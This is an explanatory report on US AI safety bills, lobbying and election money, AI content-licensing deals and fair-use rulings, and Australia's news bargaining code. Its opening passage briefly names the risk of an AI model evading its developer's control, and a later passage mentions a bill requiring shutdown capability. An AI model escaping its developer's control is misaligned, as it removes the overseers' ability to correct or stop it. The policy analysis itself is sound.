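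The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the threshold left out harms such as AI-powered fraud. But the threshold applies only to blocking a model, and the duties to test and report would apply well below it.

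Critics objected most strongly to federal pre-emption. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports (Business Today, *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*). Those rules are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi suspected Anthropic of trying to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to remove important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

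Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes a very strong federal standard. He promised to reword the draft bill so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its models. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes this reply and rejects it, arguing that the draft was not a very strong standard.

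The draft's main rival is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill includes provisions on verification, emergency orders and state law, according to BillTrack50's summary.

| | The accord | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Licensed verifiers, for the very largest developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
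| Incident reports to the government | Not mentioned in the four layers | Required | Required |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Left to the company | The commerce secretary can issue an emergency order | The Commerce Department can ask a judge |
| State rules on audits, disclosure and incidents | Unaffected | Largely overridden | Largely overridden |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing a reasonable bill, which other frontier developers had not done. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because it gave officials almost no power to write further rules and much less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic has an obvious reason for such distrust after its suspension in June.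 Anthropic's draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors a continuing role and more access to information.

The draft is good evidence that one signatory didn't treat the accord as a replacement for a statute. It doesn't show that the accord led to the draft, because Anthropic had published the underlying proposals in June. It also shows how a company can reduce regulation by supporting a federal law, if that law is milder than the state laws it overrides.

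### What Congress has done since

After the accord, on 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a tougher FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. It would also change the bill's treatment of state laws, overriding only those weaker than the federal one (floor pre-emption).

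If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, New York could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline under the July version. Under the November version, New York would keep its deadline, but the federal seven days would replace California's 15.

ARI, an advocacy group, had criticised the July version because its limits on state law would start immediately and never expire, although the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. The limits might therefore have freed developers from the Illinois audits due in 2028 before any federal audit replaced them. A June draft would have ended the limits after three years unless Congress renewed them.

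Other proposals go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these bills and counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety.

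This activity is evidence that the accord did not satisfy Congress, but it isn't conclusive. Democrats won both chambers in the November election, and they might have moved even faster if the companies had signed nothing. Congress was also out of session from at least mid-October until after the election, so the accord had little legislative work to interrupt in its first weeks.

There is little sign that Congress is codifying the accord either. Several current bills require outside audits, as the accord does, but lawmakers proposed such audits before the accord. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The accord's third layer looks more like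 a voluntary version of that draft than the source of later bills. A bill that copied the accord's independent board committee would be better evidence of borrowing, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) did not list one among the leading proposals on 4 December.

By then Congress had still not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before they lost their majority on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti.

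The president's opposition will matter more in 2027 than anything in the accord. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto of a safety bill would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump could cite the accord in a veto message, but his record suggests that he would veto a strict bill even without it.

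The evidence so far therefore best supports the view that the accord changed little. It could still help forestall legislation, mainly through Johnson and other Republicans who wanted oversight without a statute. A good test would be whether members who had supported a bill before 29 September later withdrew their support and cited the accord as their reason. None of the statements above is an example of this.

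### Who did not sign

In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary action by a whole industry reduced support for regulation far more than action by half of it, so the number of signatories matters. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and representatives of the software company Palantir came to the White House that day, but their companies did not sign the accord. Only five of the 16 companies that had made the earlier White House commitments signed this one. Apple, IBM and Cohere did not sign either, nor did any European or Chinese developer.

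Only six companies signed the accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. But the other five make some of the best-known chatbots in the United States, so a voter who knows the industry through ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI might believe that every company had joined. Legislators are more likely to notice which companies did not. Cato, which supports the accord, asks what would happen if a new frontier developer refused to follow it, and notes that smaller companies had no say in rules that might one day govern them.

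The accord doesn't seem to have reassured voters. In a September poll by AP and the research group NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Five weeks after the accord, 56 percent of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The two polls asked different questions, and many people were angry about electricity prices rather than rogue models, so the polls can't show whether the accord changed anyone's mind. They do suggest that plenty of demand for regulation remained.

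### Lobbying and election money

If Congress fails to pass a safety law, lobbying could explain the failure even if the accord had no effect. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten described influence over academic research, and nine described the control of information. The experts worried most that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others.

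These are informed opinions from a small group, and they don't measure how often the industry got the policy it wanted. They are still useful because the accord looks like agenda-setting. A company that persuades officials to discuss internal controls and auditors of its own choosing has drawn attention away from licences, liability and pauses. Lobbying and voluntary commitments are therefore hard to treat as separate causes, since the same executives may use a commitment as an argument when they lobby.

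Lobbying spending was rising well before the accord. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The company has also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote policies that favour data centres. Anthropic was also lobbying for its own safety proposals, so more lobbying doesn't necessarily mean more opposition to rules.

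Two signatories of the accord had funded opposite sides of the election fight over AI regulation. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees opposed to strict AI rules, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic, which also signed the accord, announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures are early commitments, not totals for the election. The opposing donations show that the industry had no single aim that the accord could have served.

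The results suggest that money and White House opposition have limits. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in the US House. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, four months after the White House called his bill unfixable. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. But Leading the Future supported candidates in both parties, so the Democrats' victory doesn't by itself show that its spending failed.

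Lobbying may have its greatest effect on federal pre-emption of state laws, which companies want from Congress and cannot get through voluntary measures. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the industry would accept audits, incident reporting or protection for whistleblowers in exchange. Companies that already have outside auditors under the accord would give up less by accepting compulsory audits, and could ask for an end to stricter state laws in return.

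## How licensing deals change copyright law and competition

A content licence can change copyright law without new legislation. When US judges decide whether an AI company may copy articles or books for free, they sometimes consider whether other companies pay for the same use. A licensing contract can therefore become evidence against other AI companies as well as the one that signed it.

### What the deals cover and cost

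Rob Kelly, who used to run a magazine publisher's licensing business, had listed 99 AI content deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The deals cover training, grounding (looking up material when somebody asks a chatbot a question) and display (showing a publisher's text or a summary of it in an answer). In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. By Kelly's count, roughly 40 to 50 percent now emphasise it, and spending is shifting towards grounding. The decline in training may be smaller than it sounds, because a deal can include training without emphasising it.

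The news deals began in July 2023, when the Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI. The legal scholar Matthew Sag, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket site, lists the publishers that followed, including Axel Springer, the Financial Times, Le Monde, News Corp, Condé Nast, The Atlantic and Hearst. OpenAI and Google also made deals with the discussion site Reddit. David Buttle, who founded a publishers' licensing coalition, says in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have also signed deals with publishers. Most contracts are confidential, but a few prices are public.

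| Deal | What the AI company gets | Known price |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times and Google | Times content, under a deal that came before the paper sued OpenAI | $100 million |
| News Corp and OpenAI | Paywalled articles, and the right to summarise them in ChatGPT | $250 million over five years |
| News Corp and Meta | Content for Meta's AI products | Up to $50 million a year |
| Reach and Amazon | British newspaper content for the Nova model and the Alexa assistant | Depends on use |

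Kelly calls this kind of income "gravy" because the publisher has already paid for the journalism, so nearly all of it is profit. In some newer deals, the compensation is partly customer referrals. For example, Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in answers so that someone looking for a plumber can ask for a quote.

AI companies that sign licensing deals are sometimes buying reliable access to data rather than copyright permission. Reddit can sell such access, but its users own the copyright in their posts, and Sag points out that Reddit itself could not sue an AI company for infringing it. Without a deal, a company's scraping program may stop working whenever the site changes its layout, and scraping against the site's terms risks a lawsuit for breach of contract. Sag isn't sure that any of the deals is purely about copyright in training. If a contract mostly buys access, a court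 can infer little from it about the price of permission to train.

### How a deal can weaken the signer's defence

Judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. The copier has to prove that its use is fair. Its case is stronger under the first factor if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. Under the fourth, the usual harm is a lost sale, as when someone reads a pirated novel instead of buying it. Authors rarely lose sales this way when a model is trained on their work, because models seldom produce anything very similar to a particular work.

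Courts increasingly accept another kind of market harm, a lost licence fee. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, trace this idea to cases such as one in 1995 against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles. A copyright owner can claim the lost fee if a market for such licences exists or is developing. So when OpenAI pays News Corp for training data, the New York Times can argue that a market for training licences exists and that OpenAI took the Times's articles without paying the going rate.

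US law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, and publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If all those works qualified and OpenAI lost on every one, it would owe at least $8.1 billion. The real minimum would probably be lower, since an owner can claim these damages only for works it registered in time.

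Many scholars, including Lemley, think that counting lost licence fees as harm when deciding fair use is circular. Suppose a publisher would have charged an AI company $1,000 for the right to train on its archive. The publisher lost that money only if training isn't fair use, which is what the judge has to decide. Copyright owners could also shrink fair use by selling licences to anyone worried about being sued.

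The Google Books case is the best precedent for this objection. Google scanned copyrighted books to build a search tool, and authors and publishers sued. The parties proposed a settlement that would have created a licensing scheme, but a judge rejected it, partly because it might harm competition. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the search tool was fair use and that actual or possible licensing markets made no difference, even though the failed settlement suggested that licensing was feasible.

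The same appeals court decided the Texaco case, and the New York judge hearing the OpenAI cases has to follow both rulings. They are easier to reconcile than they look, because the court thought Texaco was copying articles for convenience, to avoid paying for more copies, and considered Google's use highly transformative.

Jing, in *AI Exposes Flaws in Copyright’s Focus on Transformativeness in Fair Use*, argues instead that courts should give more weight to market harm, because an AI system can be highly transformative and still compete with the works it learned from. Courts can assess that harm from economic evidence and licensing practice. One tradition in copyright theory sees fair use mainly as a remedy for cases where licensing is impractical, which implies that fair use should shrink as licensing becomes easier. Lemley and Noti-Victor object that fair use would then depend only on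 the cost of making a deal, and courts could no longer use it to favour copying that benefits the public. The two sides disagree about what fair use is for, so more data on deals won't settle the dispute.

### What judges have decided so far

| Case | Was the use transformative? | Did lost licence fees count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (appeal, September 2026) | Barely | Yes | Not fair use |
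| Bartz v. Anthropic (June 2025) | Yes, for training | No | Training was fair use, but keeping a pirated library was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta (June 2025) | Yes | No | Fair use on the evidence presented |
| New York Times and others v. OpenAI | Undecided | Undecided | Ruling still pending in early November 2026 |

Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused it a licence (The Legal 500, *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*, 2026). Ross then paid a contractor for roughly 25,000 training memos built from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. In February 2025 the trial judge called the potential market for data to train legal AI "obvious" (quoted in Sookman, *ai training copyright infringement and fair use thomson reuters v ross*, 2025). He had earlier meant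 to leave the question of market harm to a jury.

The Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026, in the first federal appeal on AI training and fair use. The court found two kinds of market harm, because Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and had copied headnotes that Thomson Reuters might have licensed as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that the evidence for the licensing market included Thomson Reuters' use of the headnotes to train its own AI search products. The court said that the lack of licences to outsiders "does not disprove that a market exists".

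A court can therefore find that a licensing market exists without any deals, even where the owner refused to sell a licence. That weakens the idea that AI companies create the evidence against themselves by signing deals. The deals make a publisher's argument easier, but a company that stopped signing them would still be exposed to it.

The ruling doesn't settle the chatbot cases. Ross's tool only returned passages from existing judicial opinions, and the court distinguished it in a footnote from systems that generate original expression. Ross could also have trained on the opinions, which were free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply that "ease is not a justification for copying".

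In California, two judges refused to count lost licence fees. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that authors might come to sell training licences for their books, but ruled that copyright law gives them no right to such a market. Two days later, in the case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria held that it was irrelevant whether such a market existed, because counting the fees would be circular.

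In these rulings, neither judge relied on the absence of a licensing market, so more deals would not have changed their reasoning on this point. This contradicts one part of the argument about deals, which is Lemley and Noti-Victor's claim that AI companies won both cases partly because no such market existed when the lawsuits began.

Chhabria still expects AI companies to have to pay in most cases, but for a different reason. He thinks AI-generated books could flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones, which lawyers call market dilution. The 13 authors suing Meta lost because they gave him no meaningful evidence of this, and The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that his decision covers only them. They are still pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded copyrighted books while using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

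Baker Botts suggests reading the three rulings together to mean that licensing deals may not matter if a judge finds the training transformative, but may decide the question of market harm if the judge does not. Older cases give this reading some support. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training Report* cites a study of decisions from 1978 to 2005, in which appeals courts found fair use in all 13 cases where they found the use transformative, and trial courts did so in 27 of 29. But in 2023 the Supreme Court stressed that uses can be more or less transformative, so a judge who found training only moderately transformative might still look at the deals.

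The judge would then have to decide what the deals prove. When patent courts use past licences to set a royalty, they ask whether each licence covered the same thing and whether the parties signed it to end a lawsuit. In a 2021 copyright case between Google and Oracle, the Supreme Court gave little weight to failed licensing talks because they had covered much more than the code in dispute. OpenAI could make the same argument about its deal with News Corp. The $50 million a year it pays buys access to paywalled articles and permission to summarise them, and nobody outside the two companies knows how much of the money, if any, is for training.

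The shift towards grounding makes the deals weaker evidence of a market for training and better evidence of a market for looking up current articles. That could hurt AI companies more, because a summary of today's news serves much the same purpose as the article. The law on summaries is even less settled than the law on training. *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) reports that no court had decided whether AI summaries are fair use as of February 2026. In April 2025, the judge in the OpenAI cases had dismissed one publisher's claim over summaries because he thought they weren't similar enough to its articles to infringe.

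### Two parts of the government disagree

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released a pre-publication report on training in May 2025. It concluded that only some training is fair use. It counted lost licence fees as market harm even though the licensing market was young, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. It also thought a company goes beyond fair use when it uses vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing content, especially if it got the works illegally. The Office rejected the comparison between training a model and a person learning from books. The report does little to bind judges, and Judge Alsup accepted that comparison the following month.

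In September 2026 the Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling the New York court that training on copyrighted text is highly transformative and that judges should assess it separately from a chatbot's later output. It also warned that compulsory licensing would concentrate the market among companies able to pay, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Times replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies", Boston 25 News reports in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*.

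Sag (2026) points out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the judge can ignore the Justice Department's view. But the filing puts OpenAI in an odd position, because its main government ally argues that paying for training data would favour companies like OpenAI, which already pays for some.

### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over millions of books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 works and pays roughly $3,000 for each before fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Owners had submitted claims for 91.3 percent of the works by April.

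Anthropic paid $3,000 a book to settle claims over past piracy, so the figure isn't a market price for training on a book. The settlement doesn't permit future copying or cover what Anthropic's models produce. The amount reflects the damages a jury might have awarded, which start at $750 a work, rather than the value a book adds to a model.

Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on them without a licence. Under that ruling, a new competitor could do the same instead of paying the settlement's $3,000 a book. If buying and scanning a book costs $30, 482,000 books would cost about $14.5 million, or 1 percent of what Anthropic paid. This route is less useful for news, because the terms of an online subscription may forbid copying.

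### The documents in the Times's case

Filings that became public in September 2026 gave publishers new evidence against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times's lawyers quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and pose an existential threat to publishers. Microsoft had found that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83 to 93 percent less often than users of its search engine.

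Lawyers disagree about how much this damages the companies' fair use defence. Alan Chapell, a privacy expert, told Digiday that the Turley quotation probably "eviscerates" it. Another lawyer, who spoke anonymously, thought the quotation was not a turning point, because market harm was already the weakest part of the companies' case and judges could still find training transformative. The Times's lawyers chose the quotations, and most of the documents behind them remain sealed or redacted at the companies' request (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*).

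Turley was writing about products that answer questions, not about training. If the judge assesses training separately from those products, as the Justice Department wants, the remark hurts OpenAI mostly on grounding and display. It also concerns lost readers, which is the traditional kind of market harm and raises no circularity problem. The Times could therefore win on market harm without relying on licensing deals.

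Buttle says the filings show Microsoft and OpenAI pricing and trading content between themselves. He argues that this proves the content has a market price, which the companies refuse to pay the Times.

### Paying to burden a weaker rival

It is strange for an AI company to pay for content while arguing in court that it can use that content for free. Lemley and Noti-Victor see these payments as a way to raise rivals' costs. They call this "anticompetitive acquiescence" because the company makes a payment or accepts a legal defeat that it could have avoided. They apply the idea to nearly a dozen kinds of conduct, including drug makers dropping challenges to weak patents and social media companies asking Congress to regulate them.

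The large AI developers trained their first models without paying for the data. If they now sign licences, later courts may conclude that a market for such licences exists and that every developer must pay. A start-up would then have to buy its data before it had any customers, while OpenAI, Google and Meta could pay out of their existing revenue. Even without such a ruling, a start-up that copies without a licence looks like a riskier investment once its larger competitors have licences.

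Let K be the profit the company keeps because its rivals are weaker, R the legal risk it avoids by signing, F the licence fees, and D the added risk in its pending cases. On this theory the company signs if

K + R > F + D

In an example with invented numbers, a yearly licence bill of 100 is 1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of 10,000, but half for one with revenue of 200. If the smaller company would have made a profit of 60 with free data, the bill turns that profit into a loss of 40, so the company stays out of the market.

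For the larger company, F is 100. Suppose the licence removes a threatened lawsuit with an expected cost of 40, so R is 40. The company also faces pending claims of 5,000, and signing makes it 1 percentage point more likely to lose them, so D is 50. Leaving competition aside, signing would bring a benefit of 40 and cost 150. But suppose the smaller company would take 600 of the larger company's profit if it entered the market, and the licence makes the smaller company 20 percentage points more likely to stay out. K is then 120 and the total benefit is 160, so the larger company gains 10 by signing. If the licence made the smaller company only 15 points more likely to stay out, the total benefit would be 130 and the larger company would lose 20 by signing.

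The inequality leaves out the content's value to the company. If the licensed articles improve its chatbot enough to earn an extra 120, it should sign even if K is zero. An outsider who sees only that the company signed can't tell whether it did so for the content or because of K.

The strategy also has practical problems. Every large developer benefits if a start-up stays out, including those that signed nothing, so each would prefer that another paid. And while the first few licences may have helped to show that a market exists, later ones add little evidence, so they do little to burden rivals or weaken the signer's defence. The theory is therefore more plausible for the deals of 2023 and 2024 than for current ones.

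A ruling that all developers must pay for training data would hurt start-ups, but it would also expose the large developers to damages for everything they copied without a licence. Lemley and Noti-Victor answer that established companies can afford to pay those damages and can keep running their existing models while they do. That argument is most convincing for a company that has already settled its own cases. OpenAI has not settled its cases, and in September 2026 it asked the New York court to rule that training is fair use. It has also cited 20 supporting briefs, which suggests that it wants to win.

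Lemley and Noti-Victor's closest precedent for private payments becoming law is music streaming. For almost a decade, the established services paid mechanical royalties, which are fees for reproducing a song, even though these arguably duplicated other payments. Congress then made the royalties compulsory in the Music Modernization Act, with little controversy. This shows that a payment can become a legal duty once an industry is used to it, but not that the services paid in order to burden newcomers. They had reason to fear lawsuits from songwriters, and the act gave them a single licence covering almost every song.

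Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to examine settlements for harm to outsiders, as the judge did in the Google Books case, and to give private licensing deals little weight when deciding fair use. The second proposal would help AI companies, including Lemley's clients, because they could then buy content without weakening their fair use defence. Yet Lemley and Noti-Victor also accuse such companies of acting against competition. Lemley discloses that he represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these cases and has represented Meta in others. He also represented Google in the Google Books case.

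### Concentration without a plan

Licensing could favour large companies even if none of them intends it and no court changes the law. The economist Christian Peukert argues that licensing has fixed costs, because even a small company needs a specialised team to negotiate and audit each contract and build the content into its product. A deal can also be exclusive, or give one developer earlier access or a better price than the rest. Developers with more data then build better products and attract more users, which makes it harder for others to catch up.

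The known deals show little sign of being exclusive. News Corp has sold content to both OpenAI and Meta, the Times has sold to Google and Amazon, and Folha has agreements with Google and OpenAI. But most of these buyers are very large companies. Condé Nast's parent company is suing Cohere, a much smaller developer, and Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross, which no longer operates. Ross was blocked by a content owner protecting its own product, rather than by a large AI company. Perplexity and Mistral do have deals with publishers, so smaller developers aren't entirely shut out.

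The way a publisher charges for a licence may affect competition more than the decision to charge at all. Suppose it asks for one cent each time a chatbot uses an article. A start-up with 10 million uses a year would pay $100,000, and a company with a billion uses would pay $10 million, so the fee adds the same cost per use for both. A flat annual fee puts a start-up at a much greater disadvantage. Amazon's contract with Reach already ties payment to use.

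Peukert expects concentration among publishers too, because independent journalists and small websites can't negotiate with OpenAI. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers fare worst, since large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want to be discovered. Organisations that collect fees for many authors have begun to offer AI licences in the United States, Australia and Germany. Peukert, who belongs to two such German organisations, thinks the law should go further and give every developer access on the same terms.

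He also argues that data lose value quickly, so a developer needs a steady supply and not just one large archive. In an experiment he worked on, personalised news recommendations lost all their benefit after a day and a half without new data on what each user had clicked. The experiment concerned readers' habits rather than articles, so it supports his point only loosely. But the point clearly holds for current events, because a chatbot can't report today's election result from last year's archive.

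### Whether anyone could license enough

Sag doubts that licensing could ever replace fair use for the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and he and a colleague calculated that the New York Times would take about 316,000 years to publish that much text. Even then, the text would be too uniform to train a general-purpose model. Sag sees licensed archives as a supplement that may be worth buying but isn't enough to train such a model on its own.

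Most of the rest belongs to people nobody could negotiate with individually, because any single post or photograph adds so little to a model that a contract would cost more than the work is worth. In music, organisations such as ASCAP solve this problem by licensing millions of songs together and dividing the money according to what gets played. But developers can't reliably trace which works influenced an answer, so a similar body for AI would have to share the money more or less equally. If it collected $1 billion a year for 2 billion images, each image would earn 50 cents, which is below the $1 minimum that ASCAP sets even for electronic payments.

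If Sag is right, accepting a licensing requirement is a dangerous strategy for large developers, because no company could obey a rule that required a licence for every work. Developers would need the rule to cover only content that is easy to license, such as newspaper archives and book catalogues. A court could reach that result by finding market harm only where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Payment would then go to large publishers and not to most of the people whose writing was used to train the models.

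Sag has argued for more than a decade that copying of this kind is fair use, and he joined a brief in the Ross appeal. His practical point doesn't depend on that view, but it doesn't prove that all the copying was lawful. A company that can't license 2 billion images could still license the Times, and the difficulty of licensing everything else doesn't settle whether it should have to.

### Telling strategy from ordinary buying

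Legal caution is a simpler reason to sign a deal, and it covers more than copyright infringement. According to the Times's filings, an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, the company's president, about a "hack" for getting round the paper's paywall. Deliberately bypassing a paywall may violate the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, even if training on the articles would otherwise be fair use. A company that is confident about fair use could therefore still have good reason to pay a publisher for access.

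Lemley and Noti-Victor reply that caution can't fully explain the deals, because the same companies are fighting dozens of larger lawsuits. But a company may reasonably pay to avoid a lawsuit when the price is low and fight when it is high. The two also concede that an anticompetitive motive is hard to prove, and that harm to competitors may be an extra benefit of a deal the company would have made anyway.

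Companies also want current content and better products. A chatbot that answers questions about the news needs today's articles, and a direct feed is more reliable than scraping. The shift from licensing content for training towards licensing it for grounding answers fits this explanation well, as do the deals signed by Perplexity and Mistral, which have much less of a lead to protect than OpenAI or Google.

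Better evidence about motive probably exists inside the companies.

- If OpenAI paid much more for an archive with training rights than for the same archive without them, while telling courts that training is free, it would have to explain what the extra money bought. It might have been insurance against losing in court, so the price alone would not be enough.
- A company that wanted to set a precedent would want courts and investors to know that it pays for training. One that only wanted the content would keep the terms confidential, or state in the contract that it doesn't think it needs permission.
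- A company pursuing the strategy should settle its own cases first and then stop defending fair use when smaller developers face lawsuits.
- Emails or board papers might discuss what a deal would cost competitors. None of the passages that Digiday and Tom's Hardware quote from the Times's filings does so, although much of the record is still sealed.

Based on public information, an ordinary need for data explains most of the deals at least as well as strategic motives do. But a start-up that has to pay for data faces the same cost whether or not the companies that set the price meant to harm it.

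## Whether licensing deals forestall laws that require payment

A company that already pays publishers can argue that a law forcing it to pay is unnecessary. Governments have heard this argument most often about news, because they were trying to make search engines and social networks pay for it before chatbots became popular. The clearest precedent is Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which Parliament passed in February 2021.

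### Australia's unused code

The code allows the Treasurer to designate a platform, which forces the platform to negotiate with news businesses. If the two sides can't agree on a price, each makes a final offer and an arbitration panel normally has to pick one of them. Suppose a publisher asks for A$30 million a year, the platform offers A$10 million, and the panel thinks A$18 million would be fair. The platform's offer is closer, so the publisher gets A$10 million. If the publisher had asked for A$25 million, the panel would have picked its offer instead. Each side therefore has a reason to make a moderate offer.

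Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week while Parliament was considering the code. Legislators then required the Treasurer, before designating a platform under the code, to consider whether it had already contributed significantly to Australian journalism through commercial deals. A platform could thus avoid the code by paying enough voluntarily, though the law set no minimum amount.

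Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, signed deals, and the Treasurer never designated either company. They made about 36 agreements, one of which covered 24 small publishers, according to the media law professor Derek Wilding, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2026). The Greek Herald's *Independent and ethnic media in Australia face uncertainty* puts the total at more than A$600 million over three years. Treasury reviewed the code in late 2022, called it a success so far and thought the companies would have been very unlikely to make these agreements without it. The law therefore led to deals that replaced its enforcement, as in economic models of self-regulation under threat.

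The threat of designation didn't help every publisher. Meta refused to make deals with SBS, a public broadcaster, or The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, and the government didn't designate it for refusing. Once a platform had paid the largest publishers, it could refuse others at little risk.

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. The government could have designated Meta under the code, but the code covers only platforms that carry news, so Meta could have avoided it by blocking news in Australia, as it had been doing in Canada for seven months. Publishers might then have lost both Meta's payments and the readers who came from its platforms.

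### A levy that deals can reduce

In December 2024 the government responded by announcing the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large platforms that make too few deals. The law commenced on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*. It covers groups that run significant search or social media services and earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia. These groups can't avoid the charge by dropping news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*).

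A platform can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news businesses, and payments to small and medium-sized publishers count double. UTS and Stan give the rate as 2.5 percent of advertising revenue, while *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (IBFD) and *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe* (Maguire, 2026) give 2.75 percent. At 2.5 percent, a platform with A$2 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$50 million. It could cancel the whole charge by paying A$25 million to small and medium-sized publishers, so deals should be much cheaper than the charge.

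Large publishers may still get most of the money. No single deal can account for more than 25 percent of a platform's payments, so three big groups could take 75 percent and leave the other five publishers to share the rest. The government forecast that the scheme would bring in A$200 million to A$250 million a year, close to what the original deals paid.

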